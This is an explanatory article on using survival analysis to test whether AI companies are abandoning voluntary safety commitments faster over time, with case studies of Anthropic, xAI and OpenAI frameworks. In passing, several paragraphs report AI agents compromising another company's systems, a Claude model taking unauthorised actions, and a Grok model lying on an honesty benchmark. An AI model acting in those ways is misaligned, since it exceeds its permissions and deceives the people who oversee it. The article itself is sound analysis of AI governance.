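# How to test whether AI companies' safety commitments are being abandoned faster over time

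## Safety commitments and the claim that they fail ever faster

AI safety commitments are dated public statements in which AI companies promise to follow safety practices. A company might promise to test a model for dangerous abilities before release, protect the model's files from theft, or publish its test results. Most of these promises are voluntary, and the company that made one can usually rewrite it. Companies have made hundreds of them since 2023, and have softened, missed or withdrawn some. A few commentators suggest that companies are abandoning their promises at a rising rate. Testing that suggestion takes some background in both statistics and AI policy.

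### What the companies promised

On 21 July 2023 the Biden administration announced voluntary commitments from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, as recorded in AGORA's online archive of AI policy documents (*Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies*, 2023). The full text, the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), has eight items, including red-teaming (having testers attack a model to find out how it fails), protecting unreleased models from theft, marking AI-generated audio and images, and publishing a safety report with every significant new release. The items that mention particular models cover only those more powerful than any then on the market. The companies intended the commitments to last until regulation on substantially the same issues came into force, so they have no expiry date. Eight more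 companies joined on 12 September 2023 (White House, *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies*, 2023).

The next round of commitments came on 21 May 2024, at a summit in Seoul. Sixteen organisations, this time including firms from China, South Korea, France and the United Arab Emirates, agreed to the text in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Each promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France in February 2025. They also promised to set thresholds beyond which a model's risks would be intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below them. Signatories could change their approaches if they publicly explained the changes and the reasons for them, so a revised framework does not automatically break a Seoul promise. More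 organisations signed later, as the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) records in an update of 7 February 2025.

A safety framework is a company's published policy on testing its models for severe risks and on what it will do if a model crosses a threshold. Anthropic published the first, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. OpenAI calls its version the Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind has a Frontier Safety Framework. By December 2025 twelve companies had published safety frameworks, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. The other nine were Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and NVIDIA. Nine of the twelve frameworks contained conditions for halting a model's deployment, and eight for halting its development.

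One framework contains many commitments, and *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) traced 61 of them through a single revision of Anthropic's policy. Some duties concerning these frameworks have also become law since the Seoul summit. California now requires large developers to publish a framework and to justify any material change within thirty days, and companies that sign the European Union's code of practice must send each update to the EU's AI Office.

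Many of the promises are conditional. Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea in 2023, describes how they work in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). If a model has a certain capability, the developer must have certain safeguards in place, and it delays deployment or further development if it needs time to build them. For example, if a model could walk a novice through constructing a weapon of mass destruction, the company must make sure consumers can't easily get that help from it. A promise like this may not require any safeguards for years, until a model comes near the threshold, and a company can delete it before ever having to act on it.

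### Decay and accelerating decay

The claim that companies are retreating from these promises (decay) is often confused with the claim that the retreat is speeding up (accelerating decay). Evidence of decay does not settle whether it is accelerating, because companies could be retreating at a steady rate.

There is fairly good evidence that companies are weakening their safety commitments. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on large-scale risks from technology, published its *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which no company earned more than a C+. The index found that "even industry leaders in safety practices are retreating from prior commitments". It reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or voided pledges to pause on their own if their models approached a danger threshold. The best-known case, described in Williams and Freund's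 *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, is Anthropic's former promise to pause if it could not put the required safeguards in place in time. The institute is not a neutral party. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* noted that it has a long record of advocacy and that several people on its panel have serious worries about advanced AI.

Zhu compared successive versions of the frameworks line by line and found that 75% of the changes weakened or removed a commitment. The exact figure is uncertain because an AI system did the first pass of the coding and Zhu adjudicated about a third of the rows individually, but such changes would still be the majority even if a good deal of the coding were wrong. It is harder to say how much of the weakening is bad faith. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) reports that some changes may reflect learning that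 the original promise was badly calibrated, and that outsiders struggle to tell the difference without a stated rationale.

None of this shows whether commitments are failing faster over time. The 75% share could have been constant since the first framework appeared, and the institute's finding covers what four companies had done by mid-2026 without comparing how fast they did it.

The claim of accelerating decay is usually worded more loosely. In May 2025 the journalist Garrison Lovely wrote in his newsletter, Obsolete, of "an apparent uptick in corner-cutting and broken promises from leading AI companies". He also reported that a senior safety researcher at one of those companies had told him in February 2024 that voluntary governance would work for a time, but competitive pressure would take over once human-level AI was close. In 2026 Brittney Gallagher wrote in *AI companies are testing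 the limits of their own safety commitments* that "the pressure to weaken commitments grows as the commercial stakes rise". She was writing for The Midas Project, a nonprofit that logs changes to AI companies' policies.

These statements are examples of the claim and should not count as evidence for it. Lovely was referring to a handful of episodes from one spring. Gallagher gave a decent reason to expect acceleration, since a conditional promise becomes harder to keep just when a model nears the threshold and rivals are close behind. But the rate of abandonment does not have to rise with the pressure. Companies might give up their most burdensome promises early and keep the easier ones, in which case the rate would fall.

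Some events have also gone the other way. On 12 September 2026, the four biggest AI laboratories endorsed a slower pace of development (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*). An endorsement becomes a commitment only when a company binds itself to some practice. If that happens, there will be more commitments that companies can later break.

### Terms from survival analysis

Survival analysis is the branch of statistics that studies how long things last. It was developed to study human deaths and machine failures, but it also works for safety commitments once there is a fixed rule for what counts as an *ending*, the point at which a company weakens, removes or breaks a commitment.

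A commitment's *lifetime* is the time from the day the company makes it to the day it ends. A commitment made in March 2024 and deleted in March 2026 has a lifetime of two years. The *survival curve* shows the share of commitments still in force at each age. If 80 of 100 commitments outlast their first year and 60 outlast their second, the curve is at 80% at one year and 60% at two.

The *hazard* is the rate, per unit of time, at which commitments still in force end. If 100 pledges are in force in January and 10 of them end by December, the hazard is roughly 10% a year. Accelerating decay means that the hazard is rising.

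An analyst estimates a hazard by dividing the number of endings by *commitment-years*, the combined time that the commitments on a list were in force and under observation. If three pledges were followed for one, two and four years and one of them ended, the estimated hazard is one ending in seven commitment-years, or about 0.14 per year. The *risk set* is the group of commitments that are in force, and so could end, at a given moment. A pledge withdrawn in 2024 is not in the risk set for 2025.

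The remaining terms describe gaps in what an observer can see. *Censoring* means that a commitment is on the list but its lifetime is only partly known. Usually this is because the commitment has not ended (right-censoring). For example, a pledge made in January 2024 and still in force in December 2026 has lasted at least 35 months, but its full lifetime is unknown. Sometimes the commitment has ended, but the date is known only to fall within a range (interval censoring), as when a pledge appears in the February version of a document but not in the August one.

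*Truncation* is worse, because the commitment never reaches the list. A list of broken promises compiled at the end of 2026 can include a pledge from January 2025 only if it failed within two years, so every longer-lived pledge from that month is missing (right truncation). A list can also omit pledges that failed early. Someone who starts in 2025 to follow the 2023 pledges still in force misses those that failed in 2024 (delayed entry).

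### How a steady hazard produces a growing pile

Suppose that companies make 100 new commitments every January and that exactly 10% of the commitments in force end each year, so the hazard is constant. The numbers are invented, but the pattern does not depend on them.

| Year | In force after January | Endings in the year | Total ended so far | Share ending in the year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 10 | 10 | 10% |
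| 2 | 190 | 19 | 29 | 10% |
| 3 | 271 | 27 | 56 | 10% |
| 4 | 344 | 34 | 90 | 10% |

A promise faces the same risk of being broken in the fourth year as in the first. But a list of broken promises would grow from 10 entries after the first year to 90 after the fourth, and the number added each year would more than triple, which would feel like a collapse.

The total number of broken commitments can only grow, since a broken commitment stays broken. The number that end each year also grows, because each January adds more commitments than ended the year before. With *a* new commitments a year and a constant yearly share *h* that ends, the number of endings in year *n* is *a*(1 − (1 − *h*)ⁿ). This number levels off as it approaches *a*. In the example, 65 commitments end in the tenth year, and the yearly count never passes 100. Real acceleration would appear as a rise in the yearly share, shown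 in the last column of the table. If the share rose to 15% in the fourth year, 52 commitments would end instead of 34, but a reader who saw only the 52 could not tell how much of the increase came from the higher share and how much from a longer list of commitments.

The opposite error is also possible. If companies made 100 promises in the first year and none afterward, a steady 10% annual hazard would produce 10 endings, then 9, then about 8, and companies would seem to be getting better at keeping their promises.

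The number of commitments has grown. In September 2024 the Carnegie Endowment primer named three leading companies with relatively detailed frameworks. In December 2025 METR counted twelve frameworks across the industry, and by then four more companies had joined the original sixteen Seoul signatories. Even if each commitment's yearly chance of being broken stayed constant above zero, this growth alone should produce more broken commitments in 2026 than in 2024.

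### What makes the hazard hard to measure

There are few cases on which to test the claim. Of the twelve companies with frameworks in Zhu's collection, only seven had published two or more labelled versions, and four had published exactly two. Zhu's 710 traced commitments come from only twelve pairs of consecutive versions. One decision at one company can change dozens of commitments at once, and together those changes provide little more information about the industry than a single change would.

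Available lists also tend to consist of failures. A typical news account, by Fortune (2025), grouped Google's missing safety report for its Gemini 2.5 Pro model with a late report from OpenAI and a thin one from Meta. This is a sensible way to report on backsliding, but it leaves out the promises companies kept, which aren't newsworthy, so it can't be used to calculate a failure rate.

The final lifetimes of commitments still in force are not yet known, and an average over ended commitments alone leaves out the ones that have lasted. The problem is worst for recent commitments, because there has been the least time to see whether they will hold.

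Finally, it is often unclear when a commitment ended. Google told Fortune on 2 April 2025 that its report was forthcoming, but had still not published one a week later. The breach could date from the model's release or from the day the delay became unreasonable. Zhu found nine files that companies had replaced with changed text under the same web address or version label, without a new identifier. Even a well-documented case can support two dates. In September 2023 Anthropic promised to define its fourth safety level by the time it reached the third. When Lovely asked in May 2025 why Anthropic had released a model with third-level protections without the full definition, a spokesperson pointed to a revision of October 2024. The promise lasted 13 months if it ended with the revision, or 20 months if it ended with the release.

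## Stating the claim so that data could contradict it

The claim that companies are abandoning safety commitments "faster" could mean at least four things, and the same data can support one and contradict another. Each meaning has its own null hypothesis, the statement of no change that a test tries to reject.

| Reading | What "faster" means | Null hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
| Count | More commitments end each year | The same number end each year |
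| Calendar | A commitment in force is more likely to end in later calendar years | The hazard is the same in every calendar year |
| Ageing | A commitment is more likely to end as it gets older | The hazard is the same at every age |
| Cohort | Commitments made later have shorter lives | Every cohort (the commitments made in one period) has the same survival curve |

Lovely's "apparent uptick" in broken promises is most naturally read as a claim about counts. Gallagher's argument that pressure grows with the commercial stakes fits the calendar reading, since the stakes in a given year affect old and new promises alike. The ageing reading could be true even if companies are as reliable in 2026 as they were in 2023, because the risk of a promise being broken could rise with its age in the same way for every promise.

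### Counts and rates

The number of endings can rise while the hazard falls if the list of commitments is growing. Suppose that 40 commitments are in force in 2024 and four of them end that year. In 2026, 120 are in force and eight end. The count reading is true because the number of endings has doubled, but the calendar reading is false because the yearly rate has fallen from 10% to 6.7%. Twelve commitments would have had to end in 2026 to keep the rate at 10%.

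Real lists of commitments do grow like this. Companies added 173 commitments across the twelve revisions that Zhu traced. Meta's 2026 revision alone added 57 to a framework that had contained 49.

The share of changes that are weakenings doesn't measure speed either, because it leaves out how often companies revise. If they started revising twice as often, commitments could end twice as fast while the share stayed the same. Zhu compared revisions completed before and after 1 January 2026, and the share of weakenings fell from 78% to 72%. That drop is at most mild evidence against acceleration, since companies may also have revised more often.

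### Ageing and the Weibull hazard

A common way to describe ageing is the Weibull distribution, in which the hazard at age *t* is

h(t) = (k/λ)(t/λ)^(k−1)

The scale λ is the age by which about 63% of commitments have ended. The shape *k* determines whether the hazard rises or falls with age. Take λ to be four years:

- If *k* = 1, the hazard is 0.25 per year at every age. This is the null hypothesis of the ageing reading.
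- If *k* = 2, the hazard is 0.125 at one year, 0.25 at two and 0.5 at four. Commitments wear out, as machine parts do.
- If *k* = 0.5, the hazard is 0.25 at one year, 0.18 at two and 0.125 at four. Commitments that get through the early period are increasingly safe.

The hazard rises with age whenever *k* is above 1, but when *k* is between 1 and 2, it rises by less each year. The rise speeds up only if *k* is above 2.

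A *k* below 1 can occur even if no commitment becomes safer with age. Suppose a list has 100 fragile commitments, of which 40% end each year, and 100 that never end. In the first year 40 of the 200 end, a rate of 20%. In the second year 24 of the remaining 160 end, or 15%, and in the third about 14 of 136, or 11%. The rate falls because fragile commitments make up a smaller share of the list each year. *Threshold Regression for Survival Analysis* (Lee and Whitmore, 2006) reviews models that allow for this with a "susceptibility fraction", the proportion of cases that can ever fail.

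The Weibull curve is also smooth, but companies rewrite their frameworks on particular days. The EU's code of practice requires signatories to reassess their frameworks at least every twelve months, so commitments may well end in clusters around annual reviews. An estimated *k* would then describe the overall trend but miss the clusters.

### Date made, age and calendar date

A commitment made in January 2024 is two years old in January 2026. The date made plus the age always equals the calendar date, so one of the three can't change while the other two stay fixed. Demographers call this the age-period-cohort problem, and they face it when they ask whether a death rate changed because of people's ages, the year in question (the period) or their year of birth (the cohort). *A stratified age-period-cohort model for spatial heterogeneity in all-cause mortality* (2018) describes this problem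 for deaths per person-year at risk, which correspond to endings per commitment-year.

In symbols, let *c* be the date a commitment was made and *p* the calendar date, both in years since January 2023, and let *a* be its age, so that *p* = *a* + *c*. Suppose each of the three has a straight-line effect on the logarithm of the hazard:

log h = μ + αa + πp + γc

Because *a* − *p* + *c* is always zero, an analyst can raise α and γ by any amount *s* and lower π by *s* without changing the prediction. *Systematic simulation of age-period-cohort analysis* (2023) explains that infinitely many combinations of slopes therefore fit the data equally well.

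Here is an invented grid of endings per 100 commitment-years:

| Year made | In 2023 | In 2024 | In 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 2024 | – | 5 | 10 |
| 2025 | – | – | 5 |

On the ageing reading, the companies have not changed since 2023, and the rate starts at 5 and doubles with each year of a commitment's age. On the calendar reading, pressure on companies doubles the rate every year, but they word each new cohort so cautiously that it is half as fragile as the one before. For commitments made in 2024 and observed in 2025, the ageing reading gives 5 × 2 = 10, and the calendar reading gives 5 × 4 × ½ = 10. The two agree in every other cell. Waiting another year would not help tell them apart, because if the trends continue, both predict 2026 rates of 40, 20, 10 and 5 for the four cohorts, from oldest to newest.

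The data do determine α + π, the change in the rate as a cohort ages, and π + γ, the change in the rate at a fixed age from one cohort to the next. In the grid, the rate within a cohort doubles every year, but the first-year rate is 5 for all three cohorts. The fixed-age comparison is the better test of whether companies are becoming less reliable, because ageing cannot produce a difference in it. It can't separate worsening conditions over time from weaker promises in later cohorts, but either would be a real deterioration.

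Bends and jumps are also easier to attribute than steady trends. Departures from a straight line in the age, period and cohort effects can be estimated without the added assumption that the straight-line parts need, a point that *Constraints in Random Effects Age-Period-Cohort Models* (2019) traces back at least to work by Holford in 1983. If the rate jumped in 2026 for commitments of every age, an analyst could see that something happened that year.

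To separate the straight-line parts, an analyst must make an assumption, such as that age has no effect. *Methodological insights in Bayesian Age-Period-Cohort analysis* (2025), which studies Puerto Rico's falling fertility, warns that such constraints need theoretical grounds and that the choice changes the estimates. For safety commitments, there is little theory to justify the choice. A policy's text does not deteriorate with time, which favours assuming no age effect, but the people who wrote it leave and the models it was written for become obsolete.

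A more basic objection is that separate age, period and cohort effects may not exist. *The Age-Period-Cohort-Interaction Model for Describing and Investigating Inter-Cohort Deviations* (2019) calls it a conceptual error to assume that they do, and treats cohort differences as the effects of a period that vary with age. For example, a price war might lead companies to drop their newest promises and keep older ones that customers have come to expect. It would then make little sense to ask how fragile the newer promises were apart from the price war.

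Cohorts also differ in which companies made the commitments. If the companies that published frameworks late were less careful than the first few, commitments in later cohorts would be abandoned sooner even though no company had changed. Comparing cohorts from the same companies is therefore safer.

### Choosing a clock

Calendar time and age advance at the same rate whether or not anything tests a commitment. Engineers have long used other time scales. Duchesne's *Multiple time scales in survival analysis* gives the example of an aircraft, whose wear depends on its age, flight hours and number of landings. Oakes's *On Multiple Time Scales and Collapsibility* (2026) discusses an "exchange rate" between such measures, such as a car's age and mileage.

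The choice matters most for a commitment that binds only when something triggers it. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, first published in December 2023, requires extra safeguards during development if a model reaches "Critical" capability, "irrespective of deployment plans". For cybersecurity, this roughly means that the model can find unknown flaws in many well-defended systems and exploit them without human help. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the company first concluded in August 2026 that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in a model, which was named Astra. The framework had by then been in place for 32 months, but its cyber requirements for Critical models had not yet been tested.

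When this promise was tested, OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security controls. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) designated Astra the company's first Critical model. OpenAI had also stopped some training for two weeks, but it attributed that pause to a separate incident in which its AI agents compromised another company's systems, so not all of the slowdown counts as keeping this promise. Although this is OpenAI's own account, it is better evidence that the promise binds the company than the 32 months before the promise was tested.

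Companies rewrite other conditional promises before they are tested. In February 2026, Anthropic rolled back its promise to pause, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI's framework may change too. Less than two weeks after the Astra warning, the company announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it would revise the framework to cover training and deployment together. Breaches and rewrites are therefore best counted separately. Rewrites can reasonably be counted per year, but breaches are more naturally counted relative to the number of times a model came near the threshold.

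For a promise that applies to every new model, such as publishing a safety report at release, the natural clock is the number of releases. Anthropic released four named Claude models in 2023, six in 2024, seven in 2025 and at least 13 by early October 2026, among them Claude Sonnet 5.5, which Anthropic (2026) lists as a September release. Imagine a promise that has a 5% chance of being broken at each release:

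| Year | Claude models released | Chance of a breach per release | Chance of a breach within the year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 4 | 5% | 19% |
| 2024 | 6 | 5% | 26% |
| 2025 | 7 | 5% | 30% |
| 2026, to early October | 13 | 5% | 49% |

The release counts are real, but the 5% is invented. The yearly chance of a breach more than doubles only because more frequent releases test the promise more often, while the chance per release stays the same. The yearly figure is useful for judging whether a promise will survive next year, and the per-release figure for judging whether companies have become less scrupulous.

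Counting releases also has problems, because many releases barely test a threshold promise. Anthropic concluded in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, dated 28 May, that the model did not advance the frontier beyond the company's most capable model. It reached a similar conclusion about its next mid-sized model in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5, dated 30 June. Both releases tested the promise to publish a report, but they provide little evidence of what Anthropic would do with a model that crossed a new threshold.

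A count of releases can also miss the most important tests of a promise. Hale (2026) reports, in *OpenAI pulls new AI model release following widespread security worries*, that in late September 2026 OpenAI pulled a planned release over security worries. Counting releases leaves out models that a company held back to keep a promise but includes models it released in breach of one, so the failure rate per release comes out too high. For threshold promises, it is better to count models that the company tested and found to be near the threshold, whether or not it released them. Outsiders often can't see those tests and may have to settle for the ones that companies disclose.

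The test needs a rule for measuring the age of promises that companies reissue. Anthropic, for example, has published nine versions of its policy. If a promise's age restarted with each version, almost every promise would count as young and any ageing would be hidden. Medical researchers face the same choice with illnesses that recur. *Empirical comparison of win ratio and joint frailty models* (2025) distinguishes a calendar scale, which runs continuously from a patient's entry into the study, from a gap scale, which resets after each recurrence. For a promise carried over unchanged, counting from the day the company first made it makes more sense.

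Statisticians have no general rule for choosing a clock. *Time Scales in Epidemiological Analysis* (Chalise and Chicken, 2015) compared time since the start of observation with chronological age across a large collection of health data sets and found that the two could give different results. With enough data, an analyst can put several clocks into one model. The usual method splits each record into short intervals, and *Modelling multiple time-scales with flexible parametric survival models* (Batyrbekova, Bower and colleagues) proposes one that needs less computation. Safety commitments have probably produced too few independent endings to fit several clocks at once. An analyst should therefore choose the main clock before looking at the results, since trying three clocks gives three chances of finding a rise by luck.

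### A template for a testable claim

The claim also needs a minimum size for the increase, because a real increase can be too small to matter. If 10% of the remaining commitments end each year, half will have ended after about six and a half years. At 11%, that takes about six years, which would hardly change anyone's view of voluntary commitments, but at 20% it takes just over three.

A testable claim specifies a population, an ending, a clock, a comparison and a size of effect. For example, a claim could cover every commitment in the safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind (the population). A commitment ends when the company weakens, removes or breaks it, under a rule published before the count begins (the ending). Endings are counted per commitment-year (the clock) during each commitment's first twelve months. The claim is that this rate is at least twice as high (the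 size) for commitments made in 2025 as for those made in 2023 and 2024 (the comparison). For promises that apply to each new model, endings can be counted per release instead. The data contradict the claim if the entire margin of error around the estimated ratio lies below two.

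## Deciding when a commitment has ended

Deciding when a commitment has ended leaves more room for argument than any other part of a testable claim. Companies often soften a promise, move it to another document or dispute what it covered. They seldom break one openly or delete it without a replacement.

### Splitting a document into commitments

An analyst first has to decide what counts as one commitment. Under Zhu's codebook (the written rules that coders follow), a sentence is a commitment if the company is its subject and it contains a verb such as "will", "aim" or "may", or if it describes a standing practice in the present tense. Definitions, descriptions of risk and reports of past tests don't count. This definition is broad enough to include sentences about what a company "may" do. A company gives up very little by deleting such a sentence, so a study of abandonment could reasonably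 leave them out.

The rate at which commitments end depends on how finely a company's promises are divided. Suppose a company promises to encrypt a model's files, restrict who can open them and hire outside auditors, then drops the auditors after two years. If the three duties count as one commitment, and weakening it counts as ending it, the rate is one ending in two commitment-years, or 0.5 a year. If they count as three commitments, the rate is one ending in six commitment-years, or about 0.17 a year. If the company instead drops all three duties at once after two years, the rate is 0.5 either way, but the finer division counts one decision as three endings, which makes the evidence look stronger than it is.

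Either split is defensible, but mixing the two can create a false trend. If frameworks grow longer and a coder splits the long ones more finely than the short ones, the rate may appear to fall when nothing has changed. Mechanical rules help prevent this. Zhu's codebook counts items listed after "including" as part of the promise, so dropping one is a weakening, but it treats items listed after "for example" as illustrations only.

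### Text, conduct or both

The analyst has to choose whether a commitment ends when the company changes its wording or when the company stops following it. Changes in wording are easier to date, because companies publish their frameworks with dates and anyone can compare two versions. But a company can leave a promise in its framework and ignore it.

When people ask whether a company kept its word, they usually mean something closer to its conduct than to the wording of its commitments. Outsiders learn about conduct from company reports, journalists and occasional leaks, so they miss some breaches. More people are also watching than in 2023, and they will find more breaches even if companies behave as before. A rise in recorded breaches is therefore weaker evidence of acceleration than a rise in recorded rewrites.

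Since breaches and rewrites are best counted separately anyway, coders should store both dates and let the earlier one mark the ending.

### Changes short of deletion

Zhu counts a change as material if it alters a promise's scope, its threshold, who has to act, how strongly the wording binds, what the company will disclose, or what follows from a test result. Under this standard, changes of very different weight each count as one weakening. In 2026, Microsoft reduced how often it would discuss improvements to its framework from every six months to at least every twelve, and Meta replaced "Do not release" for high-risk models with "Deploy with mitigations". Coders should record which feature changed, so that an analyst can check whether a rise in weakenings consists mostly of trivial edits.

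Some changes strengthen a promise in one respect and weaken it in another. Zhu puts Meta's change in this group and counts all such changes as weakenings. Other researchers could choose the opposite rule, as long as they do so before coding starts.

When a promise moves to another document, coders should follow it there and compare the wording. In February 2026, Anthropic removed its plans for security audits from its main policy, and the nearest equivalent Zhu found was in a separate compliance document. Anthropic had expected the audits to include testing by renowned outside experts. The compliance document includes regular tests and independent reviews but doesn't mention such experts, so coders could reasonably record a weakening as well as a move.

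If a company misses the deadline for a promise, the promise ends on that date, or after a grace period set in the codebook. Coders should note late delivery, but the promise still counts as ended. The codebook also has to state whether a draft meets a deadline. xAI published a draft framework in February 2025, when the Seoul deadline fell, but Gallagher describes it as largely placeholders and counts the fuller version of August 2025 as six months late.

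A company that published its framework on time fulfilled that promise, so the promise leaves the risk set but isn't counted as abandoned. A standing promise, such as testing every new model, is never completed, so a company can only have kept it so far.

A law can also replace a promise, as the companies intended when they agreed to the White House commitments in 2023, but it has to require at least as much as the promise did. Just before California's rules took effect, Anthropic published a separate framework to satisfy them. Gallagher describes it as significantly thinner than the voluntary policy, with tiers of risk but no binding safeguards attached. If a company drops a detailed promise and only a thin legal duty remains, "replaced by law" would be the wrong label.

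If a company deletes a promise and later restores it, the deletion should stay in the data, and the restored promise should enter as a new commitment with its own start date. Companies have had more time to reverse old deletions than recent ones, so erasing reversed deletions would remove a larger share of the early endings and bias the trend toward faster abandonment.

These choices fit into a small scheme of states:

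- In force: the promise can become weakened, removed, broken, fulfilled or replaced by law.
- Weakened: the promise still binds in part, and can become removed, broken, fulfilled or replaced by law.
- Broken: the company acted against the promise but left the text in place. It can still remove the text.
- Removed, fulfilled or replaced by law: these states are final. A restored promise starts a new entry, in force, with a link to the old one.

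A commitment counts as ended when it is first weakened, removed or broken. If the company fulfils it or a law replaces it, the commitment leaves the risk set that day and its lifetime is right-censored.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, dated 19 September 2023, committed the company to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever it could not keep up with its safety procedures. The 15 October 2024 version softened this commitment. If a model needed third-level safeguards that Anthropic could not put in place immediately, the company would "act promptly to reduce interim risk to acceptable levels". Its chief executive and the officer in charge of the policy could approve quicker substitutes that gave the same assurance.

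In the May 2025 version, which Zhu quotes, Anthropic kept a narrower duty to pause. It promised to pause training if a new model matched one that required third-level security and that security was not yet in place. On 24 February 2026, Anthropic replaced this with a promise to delay as needed while it has a significant lead over its competitors.

Under a strict rule, a commitment ends at its first material weakening. By that rule, Anthropic's promise lasted 392 days, or about 13 months. Under a lenient rule, a commitment ends only when its central duty is gone. The central duty in this promise, to stop regardless of what rivals do, lasted 889 days, or about 29 months. For this one promise, the rate is 0.93 endings per commitment-year under the strict rule and 0.41 under the lenient one.

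October 2024 is the right end date for the sentence Anthropic wrote in 2023. But most people care about whether Anthropic had bound itself to stop even if other companies didn't. February 2026 is the better end date for that commitment, because the policy contained a real duty to pause until then.

A lenient rule needs careful wording. Zhu codes Anthropic's February 2026 change as a weakening and not a removal, because a conditional promise to delay remains. Under a rule that counted only complete removals, Anthropic's promise to pause would still be in force, but neither Anthropic nor its critics describe the change that way. To avoid this, coders can write down each commitment's central duty when they add the commitment to the list, before anyone knows how the company will change it.

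### xAI's limit on dishonesty

xAI's case is different because the company acted against its commitment before changing the text. Under its framework of 20 August 2025, xAI would not deploy a model that lied more than half the time on the MASK benchmark. Gallagher reports that a week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, which had lied 71.9% of the time. The limit stayed in the framework until 30 June 2026, when xAI replaced it with a general test of whether each risk is acceptable. Zhu found no public explanation of the change.

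By conduct, the commitment lasted about a week. By text, it lasted just over ten months.

xAI's defence was that the limit did not apply to a model designed for coding. This looks weak. The limit as Zhu quotes it, from the version of December 2025, covers "system deployment" and has no exception for coding models. Gallagher adds that the danger of losing control of a model is arguably greater when it acts as an agent, as coding models often do. But if the defence holds, there was no breach in August 2025 and the commitment ended only with the text.

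Companies often dispute what a promise covered. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it rated High for cybersecurity. Gallagher argues that this rating should have triggered safeguards against misaligned behaviour, and that OpenAI acknowledged in its safety report that its measures might not appear to meet the required standard. OpenAI replied that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that it had intended the safeguards only for models that can also work on their own for long periods. Coders can mark such cases as disputed breaches, which count as endings under the strict rule but not the lenient one.

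Small reporting errors can also create the appearance of a breach or hide one. Gallagher reports that a later model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, had an "honesty rate" of 49%, just below the threshold. The limit applied to dishonesty, so the model complied if 49% of its answers were lies, but may have exceeded the limit if 49% were honest. A coder would have to check xAI's own figures.

| Commitment | Ended under the strict rule | Ended under the lenient rule |
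|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's promise to pause | October 2024 | February 2026 |
| xAI's limit on dishonesty | August 2025 | June 2026 |

Under the strict rule, one of these promises ended in 2024 and the other in 2025. Under the lenient rule, both ended in 2026. Two cases can't show a trend in the industry, but they do show how the choice of rule can make endings appear to speed up. The lenient rule never dates an ending earlier than the strict rule does, and it often dates it much later. Because the record only begins in 2023, late dating concentrates endings in the most recent years. It can also hide recent weakening, since a promise that a company softened in 2026 may not lose its central duty until 2027.

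### Slowdowns in 2026

A list of ended commitments leaves out promises that a company kept even though doing so was a burden, such as the one behind OpenAI's slowdown of Astra in August 2026. On 18 August, OpenAI reported that many Astra workloads were still on hold until they met its new security standard. It also estimated that its expanded monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the workloads being monitored. OpenAI restarted a large training run on 28 August, though it had held that run back partly because of a separate security incident. Astra's phased release began on 3 September (Ruberry, *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model*, 2026), 27 days after the company's first warning.

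OpenAI did all this without changing the wording of its framework, so a comparison of versions would show no event at all.

Anthropic also slowed down. It paused training of unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents in late July, one of which involved unauthorised actions by its Claude Mythos 5 model, according to Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*. On 30 November its chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed pretraining, the initial stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The main purpose was to improve alignment and the security of the model's files, according to the passage quoted by StanislavKrym (2026) in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*. ABC News (2026) reported in *Anthropic delays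 the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* that no incident had prompted the delay and that Anthropic might extend it if progress by January was unsatisfactory.

Anthropic had also paused general releases of new frontier models until it could improve the classifiers that detect misuse. News reports sometimes treated the two measures as one. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) describes a six-week delay to a model's release, but the quoted passage about releases gives no duration. Coders should take dates and durations from the company's own statement wherever they can.

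In February 2026, Anthropic removed its promise to pause alone, but in November it paused alone. A record that tracked only the text of commitments would include the removal and miss the pause, which would suggest that the company only became less cautious that year.

The November pause does not restore the old promise. Amodei calls the steps voluntary and unilateral and hopes "to formalize" them over time. Until Anthropic does so, it could end the pause early without breaking a commitment. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) describes a trial in which Anthropic waits 14 days before using a new model to help build the next one. Anthropic could end that trial early without breaking a commitment, too. If Anthropic writes either measure into its policy, the measure will join the list as a new commitment on that date.

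Outsiders can't yet tell how much Anthropic lost by pausing. Amodei called six weeks very substantial, because leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic might have just finished pretraining one set of models and moved its computers to the next stage of training, as it would have done anyway. Another replied that faking such a public statement would be risky, since an employee could expose it. Both points are reasonable. ABC News reported that Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% that day, so investors did not seem to mind the delay.

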